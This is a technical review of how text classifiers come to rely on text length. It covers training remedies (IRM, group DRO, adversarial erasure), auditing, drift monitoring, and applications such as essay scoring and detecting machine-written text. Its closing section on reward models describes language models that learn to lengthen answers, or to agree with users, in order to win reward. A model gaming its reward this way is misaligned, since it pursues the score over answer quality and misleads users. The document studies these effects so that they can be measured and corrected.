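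Grunenwald and colleagues use the standard practical version, which minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ (∂R_e(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

Φ is the classifier, which gives each text a score, and R_e is its average loss in environment e. The number w multiplies all the scores and is fixed at 1. The derivative with respect to w measures whether larger or smaller scores would reduce the loss in that environment. If they would, the classifier is not optimal there and incurs a penalty. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

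Suppose that length indicates the right class for 90% of texts in one environment and 70% in another, while content does so for 80% in both. Two simple classifiers, one based on length and one on content, each give a probability of 80% to the class they choose, which corresponds to a score of ln 4 = 1.39. For a classifier that is right for a share a of the texts, the derivative is

1.39 × (0.8 − a)

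The content classifier has a derivative of 0 in both environments. The length classifier's derivative is −0.139 in the first, where its scores should be larger, and 0.139 in the second, where they should be smaller. Both classifiers have a total loss of 1.00, so ordinary training would not favour either. With λ = 100, the penalty adds 100 × (0.139² + 0.139²), or about 3.8, to the length classifier's loss.

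### Results on text length

Grunenwald and colleagues used these proportions of aligned texts, 70% and 90%, in two experiments on length. One was the experiment with long romances and short thrillers. In the other, each of four news topics went with one quarter of the length range, from world news for the shortest articles to science and technology for the longest. The reversed test sets contained only texts that broke the pattern. The figures are averages over three runs:

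| Texts | Test data | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film plots | Like the training data | 79.4% | 71.6% |
| Film plots | Reversed lengths | 20.9% | 70.1% |
| News articles | Like the training data | 92.6% | 88.1% |
| News articles | Reversed lengths | 75.6% | 83.6% |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) removed nearly all the effect of reversal on the film plots, but it lowered the score by 7.8 points while the old pattern held. On the news articles, it raised the score by 8.0 points after reversal and lowered it by 4.5 points before. If the only possible change were a complete reversal, IRM would be worthwhile for the film plots when the probability of reversal was above about 14%, and for the news articles when it was above 36%.

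Much of the difference between the two gains seems to come from mislabelled training texts. In the runs that the team used to choose λ, they varied the share of wrong labels. These are the accuracies on reversed lengths, with λ = 100 for IRM:

| Mislabelled training texts | Film plots, ordinary | Film plots, IRM | News, ordinary | News, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 70.7% | 75.4% | 83.1% |
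| 10% | 38.4% | 70.4% | 55.4% | 81.5% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 67.7% | 42.2% | 79.7% |
| 25% | 12.6% | 68.5% | 36.6% | 77.9% |

The main results match the table's row with 20% wrong labels for the film plots and its row with no wrong labels for the news articles. With clean labels, IRM would therefore gain about 17 points on reversed film plots instead of 49. The table also shows that IRM handles wrong labels well. They make ordinary training rely more on length, but IRM hardly changes because length is still an unstable predictor.

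The team chose λ partly by its performance on reversed data, which a developer would not have before the drift. Most values between 50 and 125 gave similar results, but with 20% wrong labels, increasing λ from 100 to 125 lowered accuracy on the reversed news articles from 79.7% to 61.2%.

IRM also helped with an artefact that the team had not inserted, the correlation between gender and profession in short biographies. The classifier had to distinguish between pairs of professions such as physician and nurse. When the test set contained only people of the less common gender for their profession, average accuracy over ten pairs was 43% with ordinary training and 79% with IRM. However, the researchers had chosen the biographies so that the correlation was stronger in one environment than in the other.

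### What the environments must provide

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs training environments in which the artefact differs in strength. Grunenwald and colleagues found that IRM can benefit from a small difference and generally does better with a larger one. If the strength is the same in every environment, the data contain no evidence that the artefact is unstable, and IRM behaves like ordinary training. This would happen with the altered Amazon reviews, since length determines the class in any subset of them.

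The relation between content and class must stay the same across the environments, but it can change if the class proportions differ. Suppose that 5% of claims are catastrophic at one office and 20% at another. The same ambiguous note is then more likely to belong to a catastrophic claim at the second office, so even a classifier that uses only content would need different scores in the two environments and would incur a penalty. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the classes balanced. A developer could do the same by resampling each environment, but would then need to correct the final probabilities for the true proportions.

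Their classifier was also unusually simple. They froze DistilBERT's weights and trained only a linear layer on the average of its token vectors. A large network with all its weights trained might fit every training text almost perfectly. The loss and its derivative would then be close to zero in each environment, so the penalty would vanish even if the network used length. Grunenwald and colleagues warn that IRM may behave differently in such networks, and they did not test a recurrent one.

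### Time periods as environments

Time periods are a natural choice of environment for a developer worried about drift. In a simulation in *ZIN* (2022), the strength of an artefact differed between the first and second half of the period covered. The method had to infer this division from the time of each example, and it performed almost as well as IRM given the correct division.

Tests on real texts have been less successful. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained DistilBERT on earlier texts and tested it on later ones, using overlapping time windows as environments. On HuffPost headlines, with 11 categories, ordinary training reached 70.4% and IRM 70.2%. On research paper titles, with 172 categories, ordinary training reached 45.9% and IRM only 35.8%.

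Time periods may still work as environments for IRM despite these results. Yao and colleagues were not targeting a particular artefact, and the difficulty may have come from new topics and words, which IRM does not address. Overlapping windows also resemble each other, and the proportions of the 172 categories probably changed over the years. Grunenwald and colleagues mention a similar contrast in natural language inference, where IRM helped little when the environments were the genres of MultiNLI but helped more when researchers built environments that differed in a known bias.

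An insurer would therefore do better to split its files at a known change in note-taking, such as the introduction of a new template, than by calendar year. It should also check that the relation between length and class differs between the two periods.

### Reweighting groups of texts

*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) also divides the data into groups but has a different aim. It minimises the loss in whichever group has the highest:

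min over f of max over g of R_g(f)

If one group consists of short catastrophic files and the classifier gets them wrong, group DRO concentrates training on that group until the classifier does better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that group DRO cannot protect a group that is absent from training, and that its estimates become unreliable when a group is very small. Like IRM, group DRO would therefore fail on the altered Amazon reviews.

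Yao and colleagues also tried group DRO with time windows as groups. It reached 69.5% on the headlines and 39.1% on the paper titles, lower than ordinary training on both datasets.

For length, the choice of groups matters, as a study of program code shows. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, examined models that read a function, a short unit of code, and estimate the probability that it has a security flaw. Longer functions are more often flawed. In the PrimeVul dataset, the share rises from 0.27% in the shortest fifth to 9.38% in the longest. Repairs usually add code, so a model that relies on length will often rate the repaired version as more dangerous than the flawed one. Bian and colleagues measured how often models ranked the flawed version higher, where guessing would give 50%:

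| Training method | Flawed version ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of CodeBERT | 41.9% |
| Weighting by length band | 39.2% |
| Separate model for each length band | 42.6% |
| Group DRO over length bands | 44.1% |
| The study's own method | 59.4% |

The group methods barely helped, possibly because the groups were bands of length alone. Giving a band more weight does not change the proportion of flawed functions within it, so length remains informative. Groups that combine length and class would avoid this. A developer could, for example, give each text of class y and length ℓ the weight

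P(y) / P(y|ℓ)

If the classes are equally common overall but 90% of the texts of some length are positive, each positive text of that length gets a weight of 0.56 and each negative one a weight of 5, so that both classes count equally. This has the same effect as matching but uses every text, although a few heavily weighted texts may dominate training.

### Pairs of texts and a fixed length

Bian and colleagues' own method gives the model the length of the function as a separate input. During training, it also compares the flawed and repaired versions of the same function, sets this input to the same value for both, and penalises the model if it does not score the flawed version higher. When the trained model makes a prediction, the method replaces the true length with a series of fixed reference lengths and averages the results:

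s(x) = (1/K) Σ_r σ(f(z, ℓ_r))

Here z is the model's representation of the code, ℓ_r is one of K reference lengths, and f gives the score. When the researchers gave the same trained model the true length instead of the reference lengths, the share of correctly ranked pairs fell from 59.4% to 39.4%. Without the paired comparisons in training, the share was 39.0% even with reference lengths, so the model needed both the comparisons and the reference lengths.

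The method did not completely remove the influence of length. Adding irrelevant comments to a flawed function still raised its estimated risk in most cases, because the representation z also reflects length. The method also lowered F1 from 0.225 to 0.193, which is expected when length predicts the class in the test data.

Another of their experiments supports including training examples that break the pattern. In the BigVul dataset, most repaired functions were present in the training data as examples of safe code, and CodeBERT ranked 60.2% of pairs correctly. Removing these functions from the training data lowered this to 47.8%, but F1 stayed at 0.572, so an ordinary test would not have shown the difference.

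Most text collections have no equivalent of a repaired function. A developer could still create pairs that differ in length but not in class, such as a review and the same review written out twice, and penalise the network for scoring them differently. Baillargeon and colleagues used such duplicated texts only for testing.

### Erasing length from the representation

A developer can also try to stop the network's internal vectors from revealing a text's length. In *adversarial removal*, a second network learns to predict length from these vectors, while the first learns to classify texts and make that prediction fail. Baillargeon and Lamontagne propose this for future work.

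In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used adversarial training to try to remove writers' demographic attributes from the representations of text classifiers. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance, but a new classifier trained on the finished representations recovered the attributes with substantially higher accuracy. An adversary's failure therefore does not show that the information has been removed.

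Even successful removal can have an unwanted effect if length and class are associated. Suppose that 80% of long texts and 20% of short texts belong to class 1, and that a classifier gives average scores of m₁ and m₀ to the two classes, whatever the length. The average scores of long and short texts are then

long: 0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀

short: 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀

These averages are equal only if m₁ = m₀, in which case the scores no longer separate the classes on average. If the scores do separate the classes, long and short texts can have equal averages only if length affects the scores within a class, for example if long texts of class 1 score lower than short ones. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* for methods that remove everything a linear formula could use to predict an attribute.

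They recommend removing the differences within each class instead. For length, long and short catastrophic files would then have the same average representation, as would long and short benign files, but the two classes could still differ. He and colleagues tested the method on images, including chest X-rays in which chest tubes were associated with the diagnosis. It recovered most of the accuracy lost through ordinary erasure and, among patients with the same diagnosis, concealed the tube about as well as ordinary erasure did.

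The method might suit an LSTM classifier, because it changes only the finished vectors and the LSTM's final layer applies a linear formula to them. It would still require long and short texts in both classes, and it could not add information that the LSTM had never learned to represent.

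## Checking and monitoring a classifier in use

No training method is certain to remove the influence of length, so a developer has to test the finished classifier and keep monitoring it after release. The first test takes the least effort and requires only the data.

### A classifier trained on the artefact alone

An auditor first trains a classifier that receives only the suspected artefact. For sentence pairs, this is usually a hypothesis-only classifier, such as the Transformer in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

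Length is much simpler to check, because the input is a single number. Baillargeon and Lamontagne chose the cut-offs for their Amazon and Yelp reviews by looking for the length threshold that gave the best accuracy on its own. The auditor should score such a rule on held-out texts, because a length-only accuracy ceiling calculated from a small collection is too high. With only a few texts at each length, one class will often be ahead by chance.

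A classifier given limited information about each example can score poorly even when the data contains artefacts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) trained a classifier on SNLI hypotheses alone, which reached 70.1% accuracy, against 88.3% with both sentences. Adding a single word from the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%. The extra word exposed patterns that involve both sentences, which a hypothesis-only classifier can't detect. Similarly, if contradictions had short hypotheses relative to their premises, the total length of the pair might not help predict the label. An auditor should therefore give the classifier several measures, such as the length of each part, the number of notes and the average length of a note.

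A high score from a partial-input baseline does not prove that the full model uses the artefact. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) edited the context of inference examples so that a classifier without the context would fail. Models that received the full input got most of the edited examples right.

### Testing whether the model uses it

If the collection contains enough non-aligned texts, a reverse test answers the question directly. It works only for an artefact that somebody already suspects. UNMASK, the method of Ravuru and Srivastava, also searches for candidates:

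1. **Proposal.** A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a rule that a computer can run, such as "the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise".
2. **Repair.** A second language model checks what each rule does on real examples, and the first rewrites faulty rules. The program then merges near-duplicates. On MNLI, this reduced 625 suggestions to 172.
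3. **Statistical filter.** The program calculates an odds ratio for each rule and class, which is the odds of the class where the pattern is present divided by the odds where it is absent. It keeps associations that are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and then requires them to recur in a separate part of the data. The ten best-scoring rules go forward.
4. **Screening.** The program collects examples that contain the pattern but belong to another class. It checks whether the trained classifier predicts the associated class more often there than where the pattern is absent.
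5. **Editing.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The rule itself confirms that the pattern has gone, and a different language model checks the meaning.
6. **Measurement.** The program records the change in the probability that the classifier gives to the associated class:

Δp = p(class | edited text) − p(class | original text)

The classifier counts as using the pattern if this probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

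All ten MNLI rules passed the screening for both BERT and RoBERTa, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Screening alone would therefore have overstated how many of the rules RoBERTa uses.

The rule about long hypotheses was one of the six confirmed for both models. Of the pairs that fit it, 60% are neutral, and removing the pattern lowered the predicted probability of "neutral" by 11 points on average. This is useful evidence because nobody had altered the lengths in MNLI to create a gap. But the pattern occurs in only 9% of neutral pairs, so its effect on overall accuracy is probably small.

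The rule with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, failed for both models. It matches pairs with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava take this failure as proof that a model need not use a strong correlation. But the rule's average shift was 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 points for negation words, which passed. The pattern occurs in about 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples.

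For film reviews, UNMASK confirmed none of the eight rules it could test on one dataset and none of the five on another. All of these rules were lists of opinion words such as "excellent" or "terrible". Replacing "excellent" with other praise keeps the opinion, and BERT's predictions hardly changed after such edits. These results do not show whether sentiment classifiers rely on length, because none of the rules concerned length.

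Editing is an imperfect test of length because shortening a hypothesis also removes content. UNMASK often removes several patterns at once, so the measured shift is an upper bound on the effect of any one of them. In a manual check, 94 of 100 edited examples kept their correct label. Small edits can't reduce a file of 300 notes to 50, so for long documents an auditor has to cut or repeat text, as in the edited reverse test.

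### Comparing the model with human scores

A model that outputs scores can be checked without any editing, by comparing how strongly its scores and human scores correlate with length. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026) did this in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* with ModernBERT, a Transformer they trained to grade transcripts of English learners speaking. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.872 with the number of words, compared with 0.659 for the examiners' scores. They interpret the excess as over-reliance on length.

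Some excess would appear even in the best possible model, because examiners' scores contain noise that no model can predict from the text. Let y be the examiner's score, L the length and m the best prediction of y from the text. Then

corr(m, L) = corr(y, L) / corr(y, m)

ModernBERT's scores had a correlation of 0.758 with the examiners', so the formula gives 0.659 / 0.758 = 0.869, almost exactly the measured value. (The formula applies to ordinary correlations, while Gao and colleagues used rank correlations, which should behave similarly.) The fact that ModernBERT's scores correlated more strongly with length than the examiners' did is therefore not enough to show that it used length more than the training data justified.

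This much dependence on length was unnecessary. Scores from Qwen2.5-72B, a large language model that had no training on these scores, agreed with the examiners' scores almost as well (0.755) but correlated less with length (0.733). The two graders are about equally good when judged by agreement alone, but a learner who just keeps talking would probably gain more from ModernBERT.

Length can thus distort the choice between models, as Baillargeon and Lamontagne warn. The ranking of models can also change from one artefact to another. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, RoBERTa scored 74% and BERT 52% on sentence pairs in which shared words are misleading. On online comments that mention particular social groups, RoBERTa's accuracy on its worst group was 56%, slightly below BERT's 59%. A fair comparison needs separate scores on aligned and non-aligned texts for each artefact that matters.

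### Why highlighted words do not reveal length

Many explanation tools score each word by its influence on the prediction and highlight the words with the highest scores. Length, however, is a property of the whole text. For example, the LSTM counter adds 0.01 for every token. If the tool replaces a word with another, the count stays the same, so the word appears to have no influence through length. If the tool deletes a word, the count falls by 0.01, whichever word it was.

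Suppose that a file has 300 tokens. Each adds 0.01 to the score through length, for a total of 3.00, and "lawsuit" adds another 0.05 because of its meaning. A tool that deletes words one at a time gives "lawsuit" a value of 0.06 and every other word 0.01, so "lawsuit" stands out. An analyst would conclude that the classifier had recognised a legal dispute, even though length contributed 60 times as much to the score as the meaning of "lawsuit".

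Gradient-based methods have a related difficulty because they measure how the prediction changes with each input, and a network that reads text does not receive word count as an input. Gao and colleagues point out that the score has no direct gradient with respect to length, so training penalties based on such gradients cannot be applied to length.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) studies whether practitioners can use post hoc explanations to find a spurious signal they do not know about. It also describes earlier work in which such explanations failed for artefacts not visible in the input. A plot of how the classifier's score changes as an auditor gradually cuts or repeats a text would be more informative than highlighted words.

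### Monitoring text length after release

Once the classifier is in use, a developer can compare recent texts with the training texts. A *two-sample test* estimates whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test suits a single number such as length. Let F(ℓ) be the share of texts with length ℓ or less. The test uses the largest difference between the old and new shares:

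D = max over ℓ of |F_old(ℓ) − F_new(ℓ)|

With 200 recent texts and a large set of old ones, a D above about 0.10 is significant at the 5% level.

The next table shows the results of applying this test and three other monitors to the length-only classifier with a cut-off at 13.9 tokens. The classes are equally common and have mean lengths of 10 and 20 tokens. The third row assumes a separate classifier that uses only content and is right 90% of the time. All figures are calculated.

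| Monitor | Before drift | Common growth, 4 tokens | Convergence on 20 tokens | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS distance for length | 0 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Share of texts assigned to class 1 | 48% | 76% | 94% | 48% |
| Mean length of texts whose content indicates class 0 and class 1 | 11 and 19 | 15 and 23 | 20 and 20 | 19 and 11 |
| Accuracy on labelled texts | 95.5% | 73% | 50% | 4.5% |

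The KS test easily detects common growth, which a recalculation of the length overlap would miss, but it does not detect reversal. If two equally frequent classes swap lengths, the overall distribution of lengths stays the same, and so does the share of texts the classifier assigns to each class. Monitoring these two quantities therefore shows no change, even though accuracy falls from 95.5% to 4.5%.

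A swap shows up in D when the classes differ in size. If class 1 makes up a share π of the texts, D becomes 0.91 × |1 − 2π|. D is 0.82 when 5% of texts belong to class 1, as might be true of catastrophic claims, but only 0.18 when 40% do.

Convergence can also go undetected. In the table, both classes end up with long texts. If each class instead came to have the same mixture of short and long texts that the whole collection had before, D would be 0, even though length would no longer predict the class.

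A harmless change may also set off an alarm. With 100,000 recent texts, the KS test would detect average growth of a twentieth of a token. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* likewise describes the connection between drift and a model's errors as vague and dependent on the model.

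Small batches cause the opposite problem with some measures. The population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring, divides the values into bins and adds up

(q − p) × ln(q / p)

where p and q are the old and new shares of a bin. A frequent rule is to raise an alarm above 0.2. With ten bins and 50 recent texts, chance alone produces an average of about 9/50 = 0.18. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that did not drift. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, and on 1.6 days with batches of 200. The KS test averaged less than half a day at every batch size. That is fewer than the 1.5 days one would expect from a single test at the 5% level, so the alarm rule may have been stricter than the paper states.

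### Monitoring representations

Tests on one variable at a time cannot detect a change in how variables go together, as Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, emphasise. A developer can instead compare vectors that represent whole texts. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) converts each text x into a longer list of features φ(x) and measures the distance between the two averages:

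MMD² = ‖ mean φ(x_old) − mean φ(x_new) ‖²

With a suitable φ, any difference between the distributions makes this distance greater than zero. The program checks whether the distance is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the old and new texts together many times and recalculating it. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) instead trains a small classifier to tell old vectors from recent ones. If this classifier does no better than guessing, there is no detectable shift.

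*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that the result of a drift test depends on the vectors used. If a classifier relies on length and its LSTM's final state contains little except a count, a swap of lengths between classes leaves the distribution of final states unchanged, and a test on those states misses the reversal. The developer needs vectors from a separate model that represents content, with length added as an extra component. The swap then changes the joint distribution of content and length, because positive words that used to occur in short texts now occur in long ones. The third row of the table shows a simple version of this check, which works only if the content classifier does not itself use length.

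Such tests can miss drift. Pullu and colleagues injected drift into a table of 137.5 million rows from an online shop. A fast version of MMD detected strong drift 80.4% of the time, with false alarms in 3.2% of cases. When the injection changed fewer than 0.6% of the target values, no test was reliable. In Singh's simulation, MMD with default settings almost never detected shifts of up to 20 years in one variable, age, while the KS test detected the larger shifts up to 90% of the time. A developer worried about text length therefore has reason to test it directly as well as use a general-purpose monitor.

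Adding the classifier's own predictions to the data under test does not help. With fixed weights, the text determines the prediction, so the combined data change only if the texts do. Solozobov demonstrated this limit on 1.37 million loans. When he changed the outcomes but not the loan data, monitors of the inputs, scores, confidence and uncertainty all registered exactly zero change. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states the same limit in general terms.

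### Labelled samples and late labels

Accuracy on newly labelled texts is the only monitor in the table that measures harm directly. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) argues that labelling everything is unrealistic in production and recommends labelling a subset. The number of labels needed depends on how far accuracy has fallen. A random sample of 100 texts would be enough to detect a fall from 95.5% to 73%, while detecting a fall of two points would take about 750. If 5% of claims are catastrophic, a sample of 750 files would contain only about 38 of them. The developer would find errors faster by labelling more of the files on which the classifier and a content-based model disagree, but would then have to reweight the sample to estimate overall accuracy.

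Labels may also arrive late. Solozobov gives delays of 30 to 180 days for payment fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. The few labels that arrive early can also be misleading. For example, insurance claims that settle quickly probably have short files, so the first labels would provide little information about long ones. Paying experts to judge a random sample straight away avoids both problems if the text contains enough information for a verdict.

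Another limitation of detectors that track errors is that they respond only to significant increases in error, according to *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026). If texts in the longer class grew even longer, the length-only classifier would become more accurate, so these detectors would raise no alarm to reveal that it depended on length.

### Retraining can strengthen the artefact

An alarm usually leads to retraining, and the new data may have an artefact of their own. For example, Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, trained Transformers to distinguish human from machine-written Kazakh. The machine texts were shorter, with a median of 153 words against 175, and 18.5% of them had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5% of the human texts. At the default threshold, one detector wrongly flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages as machine-written, but 24.4% of human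 passages cut to 50 words.

The detector missed many texts from two language models built for Kazakh, so Ozaman added their output to the training data. At a threshold calibrated on human texts, detection rose from 47% to 77% for one model and from 63% to 80% for the other. But 64% of one model's texts were under 120 words, and at the default threshold the retrained detector flagged 82.2% of the 50-word human excerpts. A developer who checked only whether the detector now caught the new models would have missed these false positives.

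Ozaman attributes the false alarms only partly to the difference in length. The detector separated the classes just as well among passages of 120 to 220 words, so length was not its main cue. A 50-word excerpt also offers less evidence of any kind.

He tried two remedies on a version of the detector trained without the two Kazakh models. First, he cut many of the human training texts to lengths typical of machine texts, and some texts of both classes to short excerpts. This reduced the false alarm rate on 50-word texts from 26.9% to 13.2% at the default threshold. Setting separate thresholds for different lengths reduced it to 1.3%, but the detector then caught only 67% of machine texts of that length. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) also calibrates each length band separately.

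In other collections, the length cue can point the other way. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) notes that language models' answers to questions are systematically longer than people's, and pairs each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its length before training. A detector trained on unmatched answers might learn to label long texts as machine-written, while one trained on the Kazakh passages might learn to label short texts that way. Short texts are difficult to classify in any case. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), human texts that detectors wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, against 421 for those they recognised as human.

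After each retraining, a developer should therefore repeat the artefact-only test on the new data and rerun the same reverse test as before.

### Essay and speech scoring

Automatic grading has the longest record of classifiers relying on length. Gao and colleagues recount a 2002 experiment in which people tried to trick an essay-scoring program. The most successful entry, which repeated the same paragraphs 37 times, got the highest possible score from the program and the lowest from a human reader. In 2021, Jeon and Strube found that XLNet, a Transformer, used length to grade essays, and that a model using length alone could match the best published results on benchmark datasets.

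When large language models grade without training on human scores, their scores can be less closely linked to essay length than human scores are. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), human scores had a correlation of 0.73 with essay length, while the median for the language models was 0.42. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) also found a weaker link with length than in human scores on one dataset, but a moderately stronger one on another. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), padding answers with meaningless text did not raise the scores given by a grader based on a language model, and duplicating text generally lowered them.

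These results fit the view that automated graders mostly acquire the length rule from human scores. They also show a drawback of avoiding it. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* found that length still had a correlation of 0.64 with human scores after controlling for the models' scores. Either longer essays had merits that the models missed, or the human graders were rewarding length itself. The link ranged in strength from 0.58 to 0.80 across essay questions, so a grader trained on some questions could give length the wrong weight on others.

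Gao and colleagues offer a compromise for trained graders. Their training objective rewards agreement with the examiners and penalises correlation with length:

loss = −corr(score, examiner) + λ × corr(score, length)

With the penalty weight λ at about 0.13, ModernBERT's correlation with length fell to the examiners' level while its agreement with them remained competitive. A stronger penalty reduced both the correlation and the agreement more sharply.

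### Content moderation

The evidence for content moderation concerns words more than length. Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK on online comments labelled as toxic or not. Six of the ten patterns it selected were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation. Removing these mentions, along with any other selected patterns in the same comment, lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 percentage points. A classifier that relies on these mentions will flag harmless comments about those groups, and it will make more errors if such comments become more common.

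Retraining only BERT's final layer on balanced groups defined by UNMASK's rules raised accuracy on the worst group from 59% to 72%. Earlier researchers had reached about the same accuracy with groups labelled by hand.

The largest effect, 67 points, came from insults such as "idiot". An insult is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, just as "terrible" is part of a negative review. UNMASK can show that a classifier uses a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether it should. None of the ten patterns was a length rule, and no reverse test of a moderation system for length seems to have been published.

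### Reward models

A *reward model* scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model further. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones, and reward models' scores have tracked length since the earliest work.

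The strength of this link varies. *PIKA* (2025) found a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward. The model scored the longest of five answers highest for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. Such figures do not prove that a reward model uses length, because longer answers may be better. As a counterpart to the reverse test, *BiasReducer* (2026) collected cases in which people preferred the shorter or more plainly formatted answer.

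Whether a feature such as length marks a good or a bad answer also depends on the task. In one part of RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, Ravuru and Srivastava found that length and heavy formatting were signs of the rejected answer. A reward model that had learned to score longer answers higher would do badly there.

Corrections for length can also fail on new data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) adjusted one reward model's scores to reduce the influence of length, but their correlation with length on RewardBench2 rose from 0.369 to 0.441.

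Unlike the other applications, reward models can cause the drift themselves. If a reward model scores long answers higher, training pushes the language model to write longer ones, possibly longer than any the reward model learned from. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting a single bias shifts this pressure to other biases, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user. A developer who monitored only length could then see it stabilise while the answers agreed with the user more often.
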